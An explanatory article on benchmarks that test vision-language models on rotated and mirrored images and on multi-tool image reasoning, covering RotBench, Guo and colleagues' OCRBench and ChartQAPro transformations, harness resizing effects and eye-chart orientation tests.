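# Benchmarks for rotated images and multi-tool reasoning in vision-language models

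## What the benchmarks test, and the terms needed to read them

A vision-language model, which many papers call a multimodal large language model, takes images and text as input and answers in text. Some of these models can also run operations on an image, such as rotating or cropping it, before they answer. Since 2025, researchers have built benchmarks around two things that are hard for these models: images that are sideways, upside down or mirrored, and questions that take more than one image operation to answer.

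In a typical task, the photo shows a page lying on its side, and the answer to the question is in a line of print too small to read in the full image. The model has to rotate the page, crop the part around the line, and read it. OpenAI's *Thinking with images* (2025), the post that presented o3 and o4-mini, includes a similar real example. OpenAI gave o3 a photo and the question "What is written on the notebook?" In the published trace, o3 loads the file, finds the text upside down, rotates it, crops the lower part, rotates the crop and answers "4th February – finish roadmap." A trajectory is the full record of the reasoning, operations, outputs and answer on one task.

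### Naming, answering and undoing

A model can handle a badly oriented image in three ways: identify how the orientation was changed, answer correctly despite the change, or undo the change with a tool and then continue the task. Different benchmarks measure these abilities, but reports of "rotation robustness" often treat them as one.

In a naming test, the model receives a transformed image (one that the benchmark has rotated or mirrored) and has to name the transformation. Naming a rotation is called rotation identification, which *RotBench* (Niu, Cho and colleagues, 2025) tests on photographs at four angles. *Thinking with Programming Vision* (Guo, Hong and colleagues, 2025) includes a small naming test that also covers mirroring, with 200 images and a multiple-choice question offering five possible transformations. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on it, while people got every image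 right.

In an answering test, the questions are about the content of the picture, and the prompt need not mention orientation. The model answers the same questions twice, once with the canonical view (the unaltered image) and once with the transformed image. The difference between the two scores is the robustness drop. Guo and colleagues did this with OCRBench, a text-recognition benchmark, and ChartQAPro, which requires reasoning about charts.

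To test whether a model can undo changes to an image, such as rotation, a benchmark gives it tools and a task it can hardly solve without them. MVToolBench, also by Guo and colleagues, combines tiny text with rotated or mirrored photographs. TIR-Bench is a broader suite for reasoning with image tools. A multi-tool task is one designed to require at least two different operations, such as rotating and then cropping.

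The published results suggest that a model which passes one of these tests won't necessarily pass the others, though none of the comparisons is perfectly controlled. GPT-4o correctly identified the half turn in 93% of the upside-down photographs in RotBench's larger set. On OCRBench, Guo and colleagues found that turning the images upside down cut the same model's score from 83.1 to 46.6. The two tests use different pictures, so some of the gap may come from the material. The gap also has a clear explanation, since the positions of sky and ground are enough to reveal a photograph's angle but don't help a model read inverted letters.

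The reverse case comes from scanned documents. *Seeing Straight* (Goswami, Ravi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could identify a page's rotation from twelve angles, 30° apart. Gemini 2.5 Flash was right on 22% of the English pages, where guessing would give about 8%. Yet when the same model extracted fields from receipts, its accuracy was 70.1% on upright receipts and 69.7% on rotated ones. The receipt test used only four angles, 90° apart. On forms at all twelve angles, the model's word-level error (an edit-distance score, lower is better) rose from 35.0 to 53.7. The results therefore show that a model can read text at right angles while being bad at identifying finer rotations, but not that it can read well without any sense of orientation.

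Undoing a transformation is a separate ability from both. A model with a rotation tool can misidentify the transformation, then correct its choice after checking the result. Guo and colleagues show a trajectory in which their trained model first flips the image horizontally, identifies the mistake from the output, and rotates by 90° instead. The first guess would count as wrong on a naming test. They also show the opposite failure, in which the model straightens the image correctly but then crops the area next to the target text because its coordinates are slightly off.

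A tool also spares the model a step it may be unable to do internally. In *Readable Yet Unpredictable*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed models a short string and asked them to predict how it would read after a 180° turn, without showing them the turned version. They used only characters that have a defined reading after a half turn (a 6, for instance, becomes a 9), so the turned image is also a legible string. Qwen2.5-VL-3B read 99.4% of the original strings and 99.4% of the turned ones, but predicted the turned string from the original in only 0.3% of cases. The best of nine models reached 6.1%. Models also did much worse at predicting than at reading when given the strings as plain text, so poor vision can't be the whole explanation. For a model like this, calling a rotation tool and reading the result is far easier than working out the rotation internally, so a benchmark that offers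 tools measures something different from one that doesn't.

### The eight right-angle orientations

A flat image has exactly eight orientations with its edges horizontal and vertical: four rotations, each with a mirrored version.

| Counter-clockwise turn | Not mirrored | Mirrored: flip horizontally, then turn |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | canonical view | horizontal flip |
| 90° | on its side | on its side and mirrored |
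| 180° | upside down | vertical flip |
| 270° | on its other side | on its other side and mirrored |

A vertical flip is equivalent to a horizontal flip followed by a 180° rotation. With the origin at the centre of the image, x running right and y running up, a horizontal flip swaps left and right, sending the point (x, y) to (−x, y). A 180° rotation sends (x, y) to (−x, −y). Applying the flip and then the rotation therefore takes (x, y) first to (−x, y) and then to (x, −y), which swaps top and bottom and leaves left and right unchanged.

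Rotation alone never repairs mirrored text, because any sequence of rotations amounts to a single rotation, which preserves handedness, while a flip reverses it. A vertically flipped page, for example, looks upside down. If the model rotates it 180°, the text is upright but mirrored, and the page still needs a horizontal flip. A single vertical flip would also have restored the page. Both routes are correct, so anyone who scores tool use should compare the final image with the canonical view instead of looking for one particular call. Guo and colleagues made that comparison when they checked tool calls for their training data.

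The order of the operations also matters. Flipping an image horizontally and then turning it 90° counter-clockwise gives a different result from turning it first and then flipping it, which produces the mirrored 270° entry in the table. If a builder records "flip, rotate 90" without specifying the order, the orientation is ambiguous.

A rotation label of "90°" is also ambiguous without a direction. Niu and colleagues rotate images counter-clockwise and note that 90° counter-clockwise equals 270° clockwise. Goswami and colleagues used a prompt that defines its classes clockwise. An image labeled 90 in the first benchmark would therefore be labeled 270 in the second. Merging the two without converting the labels would make correct answers count as wrong only for images rotated by 90° or 270°.

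The main suites with mirrored images, those of Guo and colleagues, use six of the eight orientations: upright, three rotations, and two flips. RotBench uses only the four rotations. The two orientations missing from Guo and colleagues' suites, the sideways mirrored ones, can occur in ordinary photos. Guo and colleagues motivate their tests with photos taken in the wrong portrait or landscape mode and with mirrored selfies, and a mirrored selfie taken in the wrong mode has one of the missing orientations. Leaving these out makes the tasks easier in one respect, because a single rotation or flip corrects each of the five transformations used, while the missing two would require a rotation and a flip together.

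### How an image reaches the model

Before the model processes an image, software shrinks it if it exceeds the model's limits, then cuts it into small square patches. Each patch becomes a visual token, a unit that the model processes alongside the text tokens. Anthropic uses patches of 28×28 pixels for its Claude models, so an image uses (width ÷ 28) × (height ÷ 28) visual tokens, with both quotients rounded up. In a worked example from Anthropic, an A4 page scanned at 1075×1520 pixels would need 39 × 55 = 2,145 tokens. That is over the limit, so the page is shrunk to 924×1307 pixels, which makes every letter 14% smaller.

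For the sideways page with the tiny line, resizing can matter more than rotation. OpenAI's developer guide (as of October 2026) documents two sets of resizing rules. The older set, which applied to o3, fits the image into a 2048-pixel square and then reduces the shorter side to 768 pixels. This shrinks a 3000×4000-pixel photo to 768×1024 and a line of print from 20 pixels high to about 5, which is hardly enough to tell letters apart. GPT-6 Astra, by default, takes the same photo at full size, as roughly 11,750 patches of 32×32 pixels. But if the person running the test sets the detail parameter to "low", the photo shrinks to 384×512. That setting is part of the harness, the software around the model that prepares images, offers tools, limits turns and extracts answers. Two published scores for the same model on the same images can therefore differ because of one line in the harness.

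Cropping recovers detail lost when the image was shrunk, because the model receives the cropped region as a new image with its own allowance of patches. This works only if the harness cuts the crop from the original file rather than the shrunken copy.

Right-angle rotations are fair in this respect because they swap width and height without changing the number of patches. A 30° rotation isn't fair, because if the builder enlarges the canvas to keep the corners, the A4 scan above grows from 1075×1520 to about 1691×1854 pixels, and the software then has to shrink the text further to fit. Part of the apparent difficulty with such angles may be due to lost resolution.

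Turning a picture by 90° moves every patch to a new place and also turns the strokes inside it, so an R on its side produces different visual tokens from an upright R. If the training pictures were mostly upright, the model has had few rotated examples to learn from. Niu and colleagues suggest that this makes "upright" a kind of default answer, which would fit the near-perfect scores that models get on unrotated images. This is plausible, but they did not examine the training data. Developers acknowledge the weakness. In an older version of its documentation, Anthropic warned that its models could make mistakes on rotated images and on images under 200 pixels, and OpenAI's current guide still lists rotated and upside-down text among the things its models may misinterpret.

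According to the same guide, the model does not process the file's metadata. Phones often record a photo's orientation in a metadata tag instead of rotating the pixels. To be sure of what the model receives, a benchmark builder has to rotate the pixels and check that no leftover tag makes another program turn them back.

### Tool calls and code as tool

A tool call is a model's request to run an operation. The model writes the request as text, and the harness runs the operation and returns the output, often a new image, to the model. The model can then answer or make another call.

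The simplest way to give a model tools is a fixed list. For example, the harness might provide a crop operation that takes four coordinates, which the model fills in. In the alternative, called code as tool, the model writes a short program, usually in Python, and the harness runs it. *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (2026) examines six publicly released models, of which five call a predefined crop-and-zoom tool and one, Thyme, writes code.

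Guo and colleagues favour code because they consider fixed lists of tools brittle. They say that even renaming a tool from "crop" to "zoomin" can make retraining necessary. With code, their model used operations that never appeared in its reinforcement-learning data, and in one trajectory it raised the contrast and converted the image to greyscale in a single program. However, programs can crash from a missing import or an invalid argument, and the model then has to read the error message and try again. Because one program can contain several operations, the number of tool calls per task isn't comparable between a model that writes code and one that uses a fixed list, and a limit on the number of turns restricts the fixed-list model much more.

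Both arrangements are forms of what researchers call thinking with images, in which the model alters the image and looks at the result before it answers. In *Thinking with Images for Multimodal Reasoning*, Su, Xia and colleagues (2025) contrast this with thinking *about* images, in which the model views the image once and then reasons only in text. Their survey also covers models that generate new images as a reasoning step without using an external tool.

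### Where the benchmarks come from

Researchers were testing image classifiers on deliberately damaged images before vision-language models existed. In 2019 Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published a benchmark of common corruptions, such as noise and blur, and their method of scoring a model on clean and altered versions of the same pictures applies directly to newer models. Tool use developed separately. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (2026) traces it to 2023 systems that answered questions by generating a program to run vision modules, with no extra training. On 16 April 2025 OpenAI released o3, a single model trained to combine reasoning with tools, which could crop, zoom and rotate images. The release made "thinking with images" the standard name for this approach. (OpenAI has since removed o3 from ChatGPT.) RotBench, MVToolBench and the document tests by Goswami and colleagues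 followed within the year. Suites for longer chains of operations appeared in 2026, including *VTC-Bench* (2026), which covers visual tools, and *AgentVista* (2026), which mixes image operations with other tools in long, realistic tasks.

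## Testing whether a model can tell how an image has been rotated

The builder of a rotation-identification test already knows the correct answers, having rotated the images. The effort goes into choosing photographs whose rotation can be determined and removing clues that let a model answer without using the image's content. RotBench, by Niu and colleagues, is the most detailed example for photographs.

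### Choosing and preparing the photographs

Niu and colleagues took their images from Spatial-MM, a dataset of web images for testing spatial reasoning. Spatial-MM separates images with one main subject from images with two, and they sampled 150 of each. A model has to judge the orientation of a one-subject image from the subject and the background, but when there are two subjects it can also use the relation between them, such as a rider sitting above a horse.

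They then cropped every image to a square, because an image's shape can reveal how it was rotated. A 4:3 landscape photo becomes a 3:4 portrait after a quarter turn in either direction, and keeps its shape after a half turn. If nearly all the originals are wider than they are tall, a model can pick out the sideways ones by shape alone. It would still have to guess the direction, so it would get about half of the sideways images right without using their content. A square crop removes this clue, but it can also cut away the floor or sky that a viewer needs, so the filtering should come after the cropping, as it did here.

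Some photographs, such as one of a tabletop taken from straight above, look equally natural at every angle. So one annotator went through the cropped images, accepted those with an obvious cue to orientation (a standing person, for example), discarded those without one, and flagged the doubtful cases, which made up 27 of the first 300 images. One of these shows a blank projector screen above some couches on a patio. A screen can hang from a cable, stand on the ground or sit on a wall bracket, so only the couches show which way is up.

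Three evaluators then saw each flagged image four times, once per orientation and in shuffled order, and chose the angle from four options. Niu and colleagues dropped any image that at least two of the three got wrong. This removed two of the 27, which they replaced. For their prediction test, Wang and colleagues collected 68 pairs of views from web images that can show something different after a half turn. Such images would not work in RotBench, because both views could count as upright.

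The larger set contains the 300 accepted images. The smaller set of 50 combines the 25 flagged images that were accepted with 25 new ones that met the criteria for flagging and passed the same evaluation. RotBench therefore contains 325 distinct photographs rather than the stated 350, because 25 are in both sets. The smaller set consists entirely of doubtful cases and is harder. GPT-4o recognised 99% of the upright images in the larger set and 87% in the smaller one, so scores from the two sets aren't interchangeable.

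Each photograph appears at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270° counter-clockwise, which gives 1,200 test images in the larger set (the paper's figure of 1,000 is an arithmetic error) and 200 in the smaller. The prompt defines 90° as a quarter turn counter-clockwise and 270° as a quarter turn clockwise, then lists four lettered options. The angle assigned to each letter changes between prompts, so a bias towards "A" doesn't raise a model's score.

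The human baseline is 0.97 at 270° and 0.99 at the other three angles. It comes from the same three evaluators, tested on the 50 images they had kept after reviewing 52 doubtful ones, which raises it slightly. If the two rejected images were included and every answer to them counted as wrong, the baseline would still be about 0.95, or 0.93 at 270°. The first annotator's discards matter more, because they limit the baseline to photographs that somebody had already judged to contain a cue. RotBench doesn't measure how well people do on photographs in general. All three evaluators were also computer science students with experience of AI research, and one was an author who had done the first round of filtering.

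### Accuracy at each angle

These are the results on the 50-image set when the prompt asks for a single letter. Guessing would give 0.25 at each angle. The last column is the sum of the two sideways scores.

| | 0° | 90° | 180° | 270° | 90° + 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 1.96 |
| GPT-5 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| o3 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.93 |
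| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4o | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.21 | 0.86 |

With only 50 images per angle, differences of a few points between models can easily be due to chance. The gap between people and models on sideways images is far too large for chance to explain.

Niu and colleagues published RotBench in conference proceedings in March 2026, but the newest models they tested, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, came out in the summer of 2025. There appear to be no published RotBench scores for models released in 2026. The figures should therefore be dated 2025, and they may be well out of date for current models.

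Scores on upright images are the least informative, because a model can get them all right by answering "0°" every time. Molmo-7B-O, a small open model, scored 1.00 on upright images and 0.00 at the other three angles, as a model would if it always gave that answer. Its average of 0.25 is the same as the guessing rate. It would have ranked near the top on a benchmark with mostly upright images.

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both failed at all three non-upright angles on only four of the 50 photographs. Those four tend to have a dominant subject against a blurred background, or a single faint cue such as a slight tilt of the camera. Both models were right at every angle on five photographs, mostly ones with a clear central figure or a visible boundary between sky and ground.

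### Reading the two sideways scores together

To label a sideways photograph correctly, a model has to recognise that the photograph is sideways and then name the direction of rotation. If the model succeeds at the first step with probability *s*, and then at the second with probability *d*, its accuracy on sideways images is *s* × *d*.

Most models favour one direction, so *d* differs between the two angles. Suppose it is *d*₉₀ for images at 90° and *d*₂₇₀ for images at 270°, and that the model recognises both kinds as sideways equally often. Then

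accuracy at 90° + accuracy at 270° = *s* × (*d*₉₀ + *d*₂₇₀) = 2*sd*,

where *d* is now the average of the two. A preference for one answer raises one accuracy and lowers the other by the same amount, and leaves the sum alone. A model that answers "90°" for every sideways image has *d*₉₀ = 1 and *d*₂₇₀ = 0, an average of 0.5, the same as a model that flips a coin.

If a model can't tell the directions apart, the sum equals *s* and can't exceed 1. A sum clearly above 1 is therefore evidence that it can. A sum of 1 or less is ambiguous. GPT-5 could have scored 1.00 by recognising every sideways image and guessing the direction (*s* = 1, *d* = 0.5), or by telling the directions apart well but often mistaking sideways images for upright or upside-down ones.

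A second experiment by Niu and colleagues distinguishes between these readings. They used only sideways images, told the model so, and asked which of the two rotations each image had. Accuracy on this binary test equals *d*. GPT-5 was right on 41 of 50 counter-clockwise images and 37 of 50 clockwise ones, so its *d* is about 0.78. A sum of 1.00 then implies that *s* is about 0.64. The binary prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, so the fairer comparison may be GPT-5's four-way result with that kind of prompt (0.53 and 0.57), which puts *s* at about 0.71. By either estimate, GPT-5 failed to recognise roughly a third of the sideways photographs as sideways. Niu and colleagues also conclude that it often confuses the sideways orientations with the other two. Both estimates assume that GPT-5 judges direction equally well on the photographs it would have recognised as sideways and on those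 it would have missed.

GPT-4o took the binary test on the larger set and produced the opposite pattern:

| True rotation | GPT-4o answered counter-clockwise | GPT-4o answered clockwise |
|---|---|---|
| 90° counter-clockwise | 248 | 52 |
| 90° clockwise | 259 | 41 |

GPT-4o was right on 248 + 41 = 289 of 600 images, or 48%, which is no better than chance. It answered "counter-clockwise" 507 times, or 85% of the time. On the same photographs in the four-way test, with step-by-step reasoning, its sideways scores were 0.57 and 0.32. With *d* at 0.48, this gives an *s* of about 0.92, so GPT-4o nearly always noticed that a photograph was on its side but could not tell which side. Its sum on the smaller set is close to GPT-5's, and a reader who saw only the two sums would think the models had the same weakness. Publishing the full confusion matrix (a table of true angles against the answers given)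 would prevent this mistake, because readers could calculate *s* directly from it.

Two numbers in the RotBench paper conflict with its tables. Niu and colleagues write that GPT-4o correctly identified 52 of the 300 clockwise images. Their table, reproduced above, shows 41; the 52 are counter-clockwise images that GPT-4o called clockwise. They also write that GPT-4o misread 459 of the 90° images as 270° in the four-way test with step-by-step reasoning. That count covers 900 images over three runs, and at an accuracy of 0.57, GPT-4o made only about 387 errors of any kind on them. Neither mistake in the paper changes the conclusion about GPT-4o, but the two figures are not safe to reuse.

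GPT-4o may also favour the number 90 rather than the counter-clockwise direction. The binary prompt asked whether the image had been rotated "90 or 270 degrees counter-clockwise", so the table's "counter-clockwise" column counts answers of "90". Niu and colleagues also repeated the four-way test on the smaller set with all angles defined clockwise. If GPT-4o had favoured the counter-clockwise direction, its high score would have moved to 270° clockwise, which is the same rotation as 90° counter-clockwise. Instead it scored 0.66 at 90° clockwise and 0.20 at 270° clockwise, almost the same as its 0.65 at 90° and 0.21 at 270° under the original labels. It got most of the same photographs wrong when their rotation was labelled "270" and right when it was labelled "90". Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, behaved the same way. Niu and colleagues take the matching scores to mean that the choice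 of direction is arbitrary, which is true, but the scores also suggest that shuffling the answer letters isn't enough to remove a preference for a number. A benchmark builder could avoid the numbers by asking which edge of the image the top of the scene faces.

### Captions, depth maps and step-by-step reasoning

Niu and colleagues gave the models several kinds of help. They produced each aid separately for every rotated version of a photograph, so that nothing from the upright version could leak in. For GPT-4o on the larger set, the sideways scores were:

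| Help given | 90° | 270° | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0.88 |
| Caption | 0.65 | 0.23 | 0.88 |
| Depth map | 0.55 | 0.26 | 0.81 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.89 |
| Rotation grid | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.90 |
| Rotation grid with instructions | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.87 |
| Everything together | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.82 |

With the help, GPT-4o's accuracy on images rotated 270° rose from 0.19 to 0.41, but the sum of its 90° and 270° accuracies hardly changed. The help changed how often the model answered "90°" and did not improve its ability to tell the two directions apart.

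GPT-4o wrote the captions, so they could help a weaker model recognize upside-down images, which GPT-4o already did well. With them, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on those images rose from 0.05 to 0.23. But the captions could hardly help a model judge direction if GPT-4o could not. Niu and colleagues examined this with scene graphs, lists of relations such as "horse, above, person", which GPT-4o also wrote. Rotating a picture should change nearly every relation except "front" and "behind". Yet about a third of the relations were the same for the upright and sideways versions of a photograph, compared with 16% for the upright and upside-down versions. GPT-4o was apparently describing many sideways scenes as they would normally look. The depth maps came from a separate model and slightly lowered GPT-4o's sum.

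Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to write out its reasoning before it answers, had mixed effects. GPT-5's two scores on sideways images went from 0.41 and 0.59 to 0.53 and 0.57. The sum of o3's two scores stayed at 0.93. GPT-4.1's scores moved further apart, from 0.63 and 0.19 to 0.88 and 0.03. In Niu and colleagues' results, accuracy on upside-down images fell from 0.50 to 0.44 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.48 to 0.42 for Claude Opus 4.1, although they write that chain-of-thought prompting improved it for every model.

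GPT-4o's written reasoning in one example shows that the error can come from faulty geometry even when the model locates the sky correctly. The photograph had been turned 90° clockwise, which puts the sky on the right. GPT-4o correctly placed the sky on the right but attributed this to a 90° *counter-clockwise* rotation. It rejected "270 degrees clockwise" as a different rotation that would put the sky on the left, though 270° clockwise and 90° counter-clockwise are the same. This single example can't show how often sideways errors come from faulty reasoning rather than faulty vision.

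### Showing all four rotations

The rotation grid is a single picture with four panels, showing the test image and copies of it turned by a further 90°, 180° and 270°. Each panel is labelled with its added rotation. A model that recognises upright pictures well can look for the upright panel and use its label to work out how the test image was rotated. In the version with instructions, the prompt describes this procedure.

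Gemini 2.5 Pro benefited the most. With the instructed grid it scored 0.71 at 90° and 0.74 at 270°. The sum, 1.45, was by far the highest of any model in the study and too high to come from guessing. The model may not have become better at judging direction, though, since it could have found the upright panel and subtracted the number on its label. With the plain grid, o3 scored 0.23 at 90° and 0.81 at 270°, so its sum rose only from 0.93 to 1.04 while its answers shifted towards 270°. Weaker models did worse with the grid than without it. On the larger set, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.63 at 90° with step-by-step reasoning alone but 0.07 with the grid.

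The grid prompt that Niu and colleagues printed describes two different panels as rotated by 270°. If the models received it in that form, a model following the procedure on an image at 270° would find the upright copy, read the wrong label, and answer 90°. That error would have lowered the 270° scores, so it can't explain why o3 did so well at that angle.

Rotation voting uses the same four views but shows them one at a time. The harness turns the test image by 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, and asks the model for the rotation of each version in a separate call. It then normalises each answer by subtracting the turn it added, and takes the most common result. Suppose the image is at 270°, and the model recognises upright and upside-down pictures but answers "90°" for anything sideways:

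| Turn added | Image is now at | Model's answer | Answer minus added turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 270° | 90° | 90° |
| 90° | 0° | 0° | −90° = 270° |
| 180° | 90° | 90° | −90° = 270° |
| 270° | 180° | 180° | −90° = 270° |

The vote is three to one for 270°, which is correct, even though the model's direct answer was wrong. Voting works for any starting angle because the four views always cover all four orientations and this model errs on only one of them. It would give the model a perfect score even though the model can't tell the two sideways directions apart, because the harness rotates the image in a known direction.

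Under voting, a model that guesses at random on sideways views does slightly worse than one with a fixed bias. It gets both sideways views wrong a quarter of the time, and both wrong votes then go to the angle opposite the true one, which produces a two-two tie. A model that answers "0°" to everything produces four different votes, which give no information about the image's orientation.

Niu and colleagues report that voting clearly improved the weaker models, but that it takes several calls per image and requires knowing the possible angles in advance. Voting may be a reasonable way to straighten scans. However, a ranking shouldn't mix voting scores with single-answer scores, because a voting score measures the model and the harness together.

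### Training and worked examples

Niu and colleagues also tried to correct this weakness by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 1,000 photographs from MS COCO, a widely used image collection. They avoided the unused images in Spatial-MM because some of its pictures are near-duplicates, so the training data could have included near-copies of test images.

Accuracy on upside-down images rose from near zero to about 0.8 after roughly 7,000 training images, counting repeats, and upright accuracy stayed high. The two sideways scores rose and fell throughout, and each gain at one angle came with a loss at the other. The preference between "90°" and "270°" kept changing while *d* did not. Niu and colleagues suggest that training was moving between two local optima, states that small adjustments can't improve on. They also suspect that the vision encoder, the part of the model that turns pixels into visual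 tokens, doesn't pass on enough information about direction. The experiment covers one small model and a light form of fine-tuning that adjusts a small set of added weights, so it doesn't rule out success with more training.

Labelled examples in the prompt didn't help either. With ten example photographs, each shown at all four orientations with its correct angle, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 0.59 at 90° and 0.06 at 270°, compared with 0.51 and 0.09 without examples. If the model had only been unsure what "counter-clockwise" meant, the forty labelled images should have resolved that.

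*SSL-R1* (2026), a training method for vision-language models, includes a rotation task in which the model receives the original image next to the rotated one and has to give the clockwise angle between them. This requires comparing the two images, but not knowing how the scene normally looks. A benchmark that ran the task with and without the original image, using the same photographs, could separate errors in recognising "upright" from errors in naming the rotation, without relying on the assumptions behind 2*sd*.

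### Angles between the right angles

When Niu and colleagues rotated the larger set by random whole-number angles and asked for the angle in degrees, they measured the error the short way round the circle:

error = min(|*estimate* − *true*|, 360 − |*estimate* − *true*|).

The error is the smaller angle between the answer and the true rotation, so an answer of 350° for an image at 10° is off by 20°, not 340°. GPT-4o's average error was 61° and Qwen2.5-VL-7B's was 89°. Random answers would be off by 90° on average, because their errors would be spread evenly between 0° and 180°, so Qwen2.5-VL-7B did about as well as random guessing.

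In another version, the models chose from ranges of angles. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 0.38 with four ranges to 0.28 with eight and 0.17 with eighteen. Random guessing also becomes less accurate as options are added, so the decline alone doesn't establish the lack of fine-grained ability that Niu and colleagues infer from it. Relative to guessing, GPT-4o improved, from 1.5 times the guessing rate with four ranges to about three times with eighteen. A better comparison is with the same photographs at right angles, where GPT-4o averaged 0.70, also with four options, against 0.38 with four ranges. This suggests that tilted images are harder for it even when the answer only has to be rough.

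An image's shape can also reveal rotations that aren't multiples of 90°. Tilting a picture on an upright canvas leaves blank corners, and their edges show the exact tilt, up to a multiple of 90°. Cropping the picture to a circle removes this clue.

### Adding mirrored images to the options

Unlike RotBench, the 200-image diagnostic by Guo and colleagues includes mirrored images. Its five answer options are the three rotations and the two flips. If the images were spread evenly, each option would be correct for about 40 of them. Random guessing would average 20% accuracy.

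The answer options don't include "unchanged", so a model can't score points by calling every image upright, as Molmo-7B-O did on RotBench. But a horizontally flipped photograph of a beach looks like an ordinary one, so a model that detects nothing wrong with it can pick the horizontal flip by elimination. Adding unaltered images, with an option for them, would prevent this.

Telling a half turn from a vertical flip is harder, because one is the mirror image of the other. A model needs something in the picture with a known handedness, such as text, a clock face or a car's steering wheel. The people in the test got every image right, so the pictures presumably contained such things, but anyone building a similar test from general photographs would have to filter for them, much as Niu and colleagues filtered for a visible "up". Guo and colleagues' description of the diagnostic doesn't mention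 square crops. If the photographs kept their original shapes, models may have recognized some sideways images by their shape.

Guo and colleagues used GPT-5 to produce example trajectories for training. Because of the poor results, they gave it metadata about the required tool rather than trusting it to work out which correction an image needed.

### Orientation without a scene

*Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (Wasif, Sandhu and Hu, 2026) tested whether models can tell which way a letter points when the image contains no scene. It used the eye chart for patients who can't read Roman letters, on which every letter is an E pointing right, left, up or down. Six charts had 61 Es each, in rows of decreasing size. The Es all pointed the same way on four of these charts and in varying directions on the other two. A seventh chart, with ordinary letters,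 served as a control. Operators uploaded the charts to the consumer chat apps of Claude, GPT, Grok and Gemini, using both a fast mode and a mode with extended reasoning.

| | Fast mode | Extended reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 97.0% | 93.3% |
| Claude | 76.3% | 78.9% |
| Grok | 64.1% | 96.6% |
| Gemini | 43.0% | 64.4% |

The errors follow the patterns from RotBench. An E with its arms pointing up is an ordinary E turned 90° counter-clockwise, and an E with its arms pointing down is one turned 90° clockwise. In fast mode, Claude scored 100% on the "down" chart and 0% on the "up" chart, where it mostly answered "down". It detected that the letters were on their side but mostly gave the same direction for both charts, as GPT-4o did with photographs. Gemini in fast mode scored close to 0% on both charts and 11% on "left". Most of its wrong answers were "right", the way a normal E points, so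 it seems to default to treating the letters as upright.

On the charts with a single direction, the models nearly always gave the same answer for every letter. Gemini in fast mode did so in 96% of trials, but its overall accuracy was 43%, so consistency does not indicate correctness here. Because the answers within a chart are so uniform, its 61 letters provide little more information than one observation. Wasif and colleagues calculated their confidence intervals as if all 50,420 letter judgements were independent, which makes their interval for Claude in fast mode, 74.9% to 77.7%, much too narrow. The 920 trials are a more realistic sample size.

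Wasif and colleagues also had results from an earlier evaluation of Claude through the API, which developers use to send requests from a program. With a prompt that included a rule for working out an E's direction from its shape, Claude scored 98.6% through the API, against 71.7% in the chat app's fast mode and 73.8% with extended reasoning. Nearly all the difference came from the "up" chart, which Claude read perfectly through the API. In their abstract, they describe the difference as a loss of 25 to 27 points in the consumer app.

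With the shorter prompt, which leaves out the rule, the gap reverses. Claude scored 50.1% through the API, while its chat results work out at about 80% in fast mode and 83% with extended reasoning. Including the rule therefore raised the API score by almost 50 points but lowered the chat scores by 8 or 9. The cause is unclear from the study. The chat app may resize images differently and adds its own system prompt. The operators also didn't always log the exact model version, so the API and chat tests may not have reached the same model. Because the differences are this large, published orientation scores can be compared only if they are reported with the prompt, route of access, model version and date.

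## Testing whether a model still answers correctly from a rotated or mirrored image

Someone who uploads a sideways photo of a receipt usually wants to know the total and doesn't care whether the model can name the angle. To test whether the model still answers correctly, a builder can rotate or mirror the images in an existing question set and keep the same questions and answers. Changing only the orientation is difficult, because software may resize the files or rotate them again, and the correct answers to some questions change with the orientation.

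### Text and charts in six orientations

Guo and colleagues made five transformed copies each of OCRBench and ChartQAPro, using three rotations, a horizontal flip and a vertical flip. They chose these benchmarks because the two depend on text to different degrees. *OCRBench* (2023) tests reading in five areas, which are plain text recognition, questions about text in scenes, questions about documents, extraction of key fields, and handwritten formulas. A model must read characters accurately to score high on the unaltered images. *ChartQAPro* (Masry, Islam and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,948 questions about 1,341 charts, dashboards and infographics, and more than half of the questions require calculation or visual reasoning. Guo and colleagues argue that a model can answer such questions without recognising every character.

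These are the OCRBench scores for six of the fifteen models. The second column of numbers, which isn't in the paper, is the mean of the five scores on transformed images.

| OCRBench | Upright | Mean of the five | 90° | 180° | 270° | Horizontal flip | Vertical flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.1 | 46.6 | 61.9 | 46.6 | 63.7 | 48.1 | 12.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.1 | 57.7 | 68.2 | 67.9 | 71.5 | 39.4 | 41.3 |
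| Qwen3-VL-235B | 88.8 | 58.3 | 76.4 | 71.0 | 74.3 | 45.9 | 23.8 |
| InternVL3.5-241B | 92.3 | 36.6 | 58.2 | 32.4 | 57.6 | 25.6 | 9.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.4 | 49.9 | 70.2 | 58.0 | 71.7 | 32.4 | 17.0 |
| CodeVision-7B | 87.2 | 70.6 | 72.3 | 73.1 | 75.2 | 65.1 | 67.4 |

The same models on ChartQAPro:

| ChartQAPro | Upright | Mean of the five | 90° | 180° | 270° | Horizontal flip | Vertical flip |
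|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.3 | 34.9 | 40.9 | 33.8 | 41.3 | 33.1 | 25.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.8 | 57.8 | 63.8 | 59.7 | 61.6 | 45.6 | 58.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 56.9 | 39.3 | 45.0 | 43.4 | 46.9 | 35.1 | 26.0 |
| InternVL3.5-241B | 45.9 | 26.9 | 31.5 | 24.4 | 34.7 | 22.5 | 21.3 |
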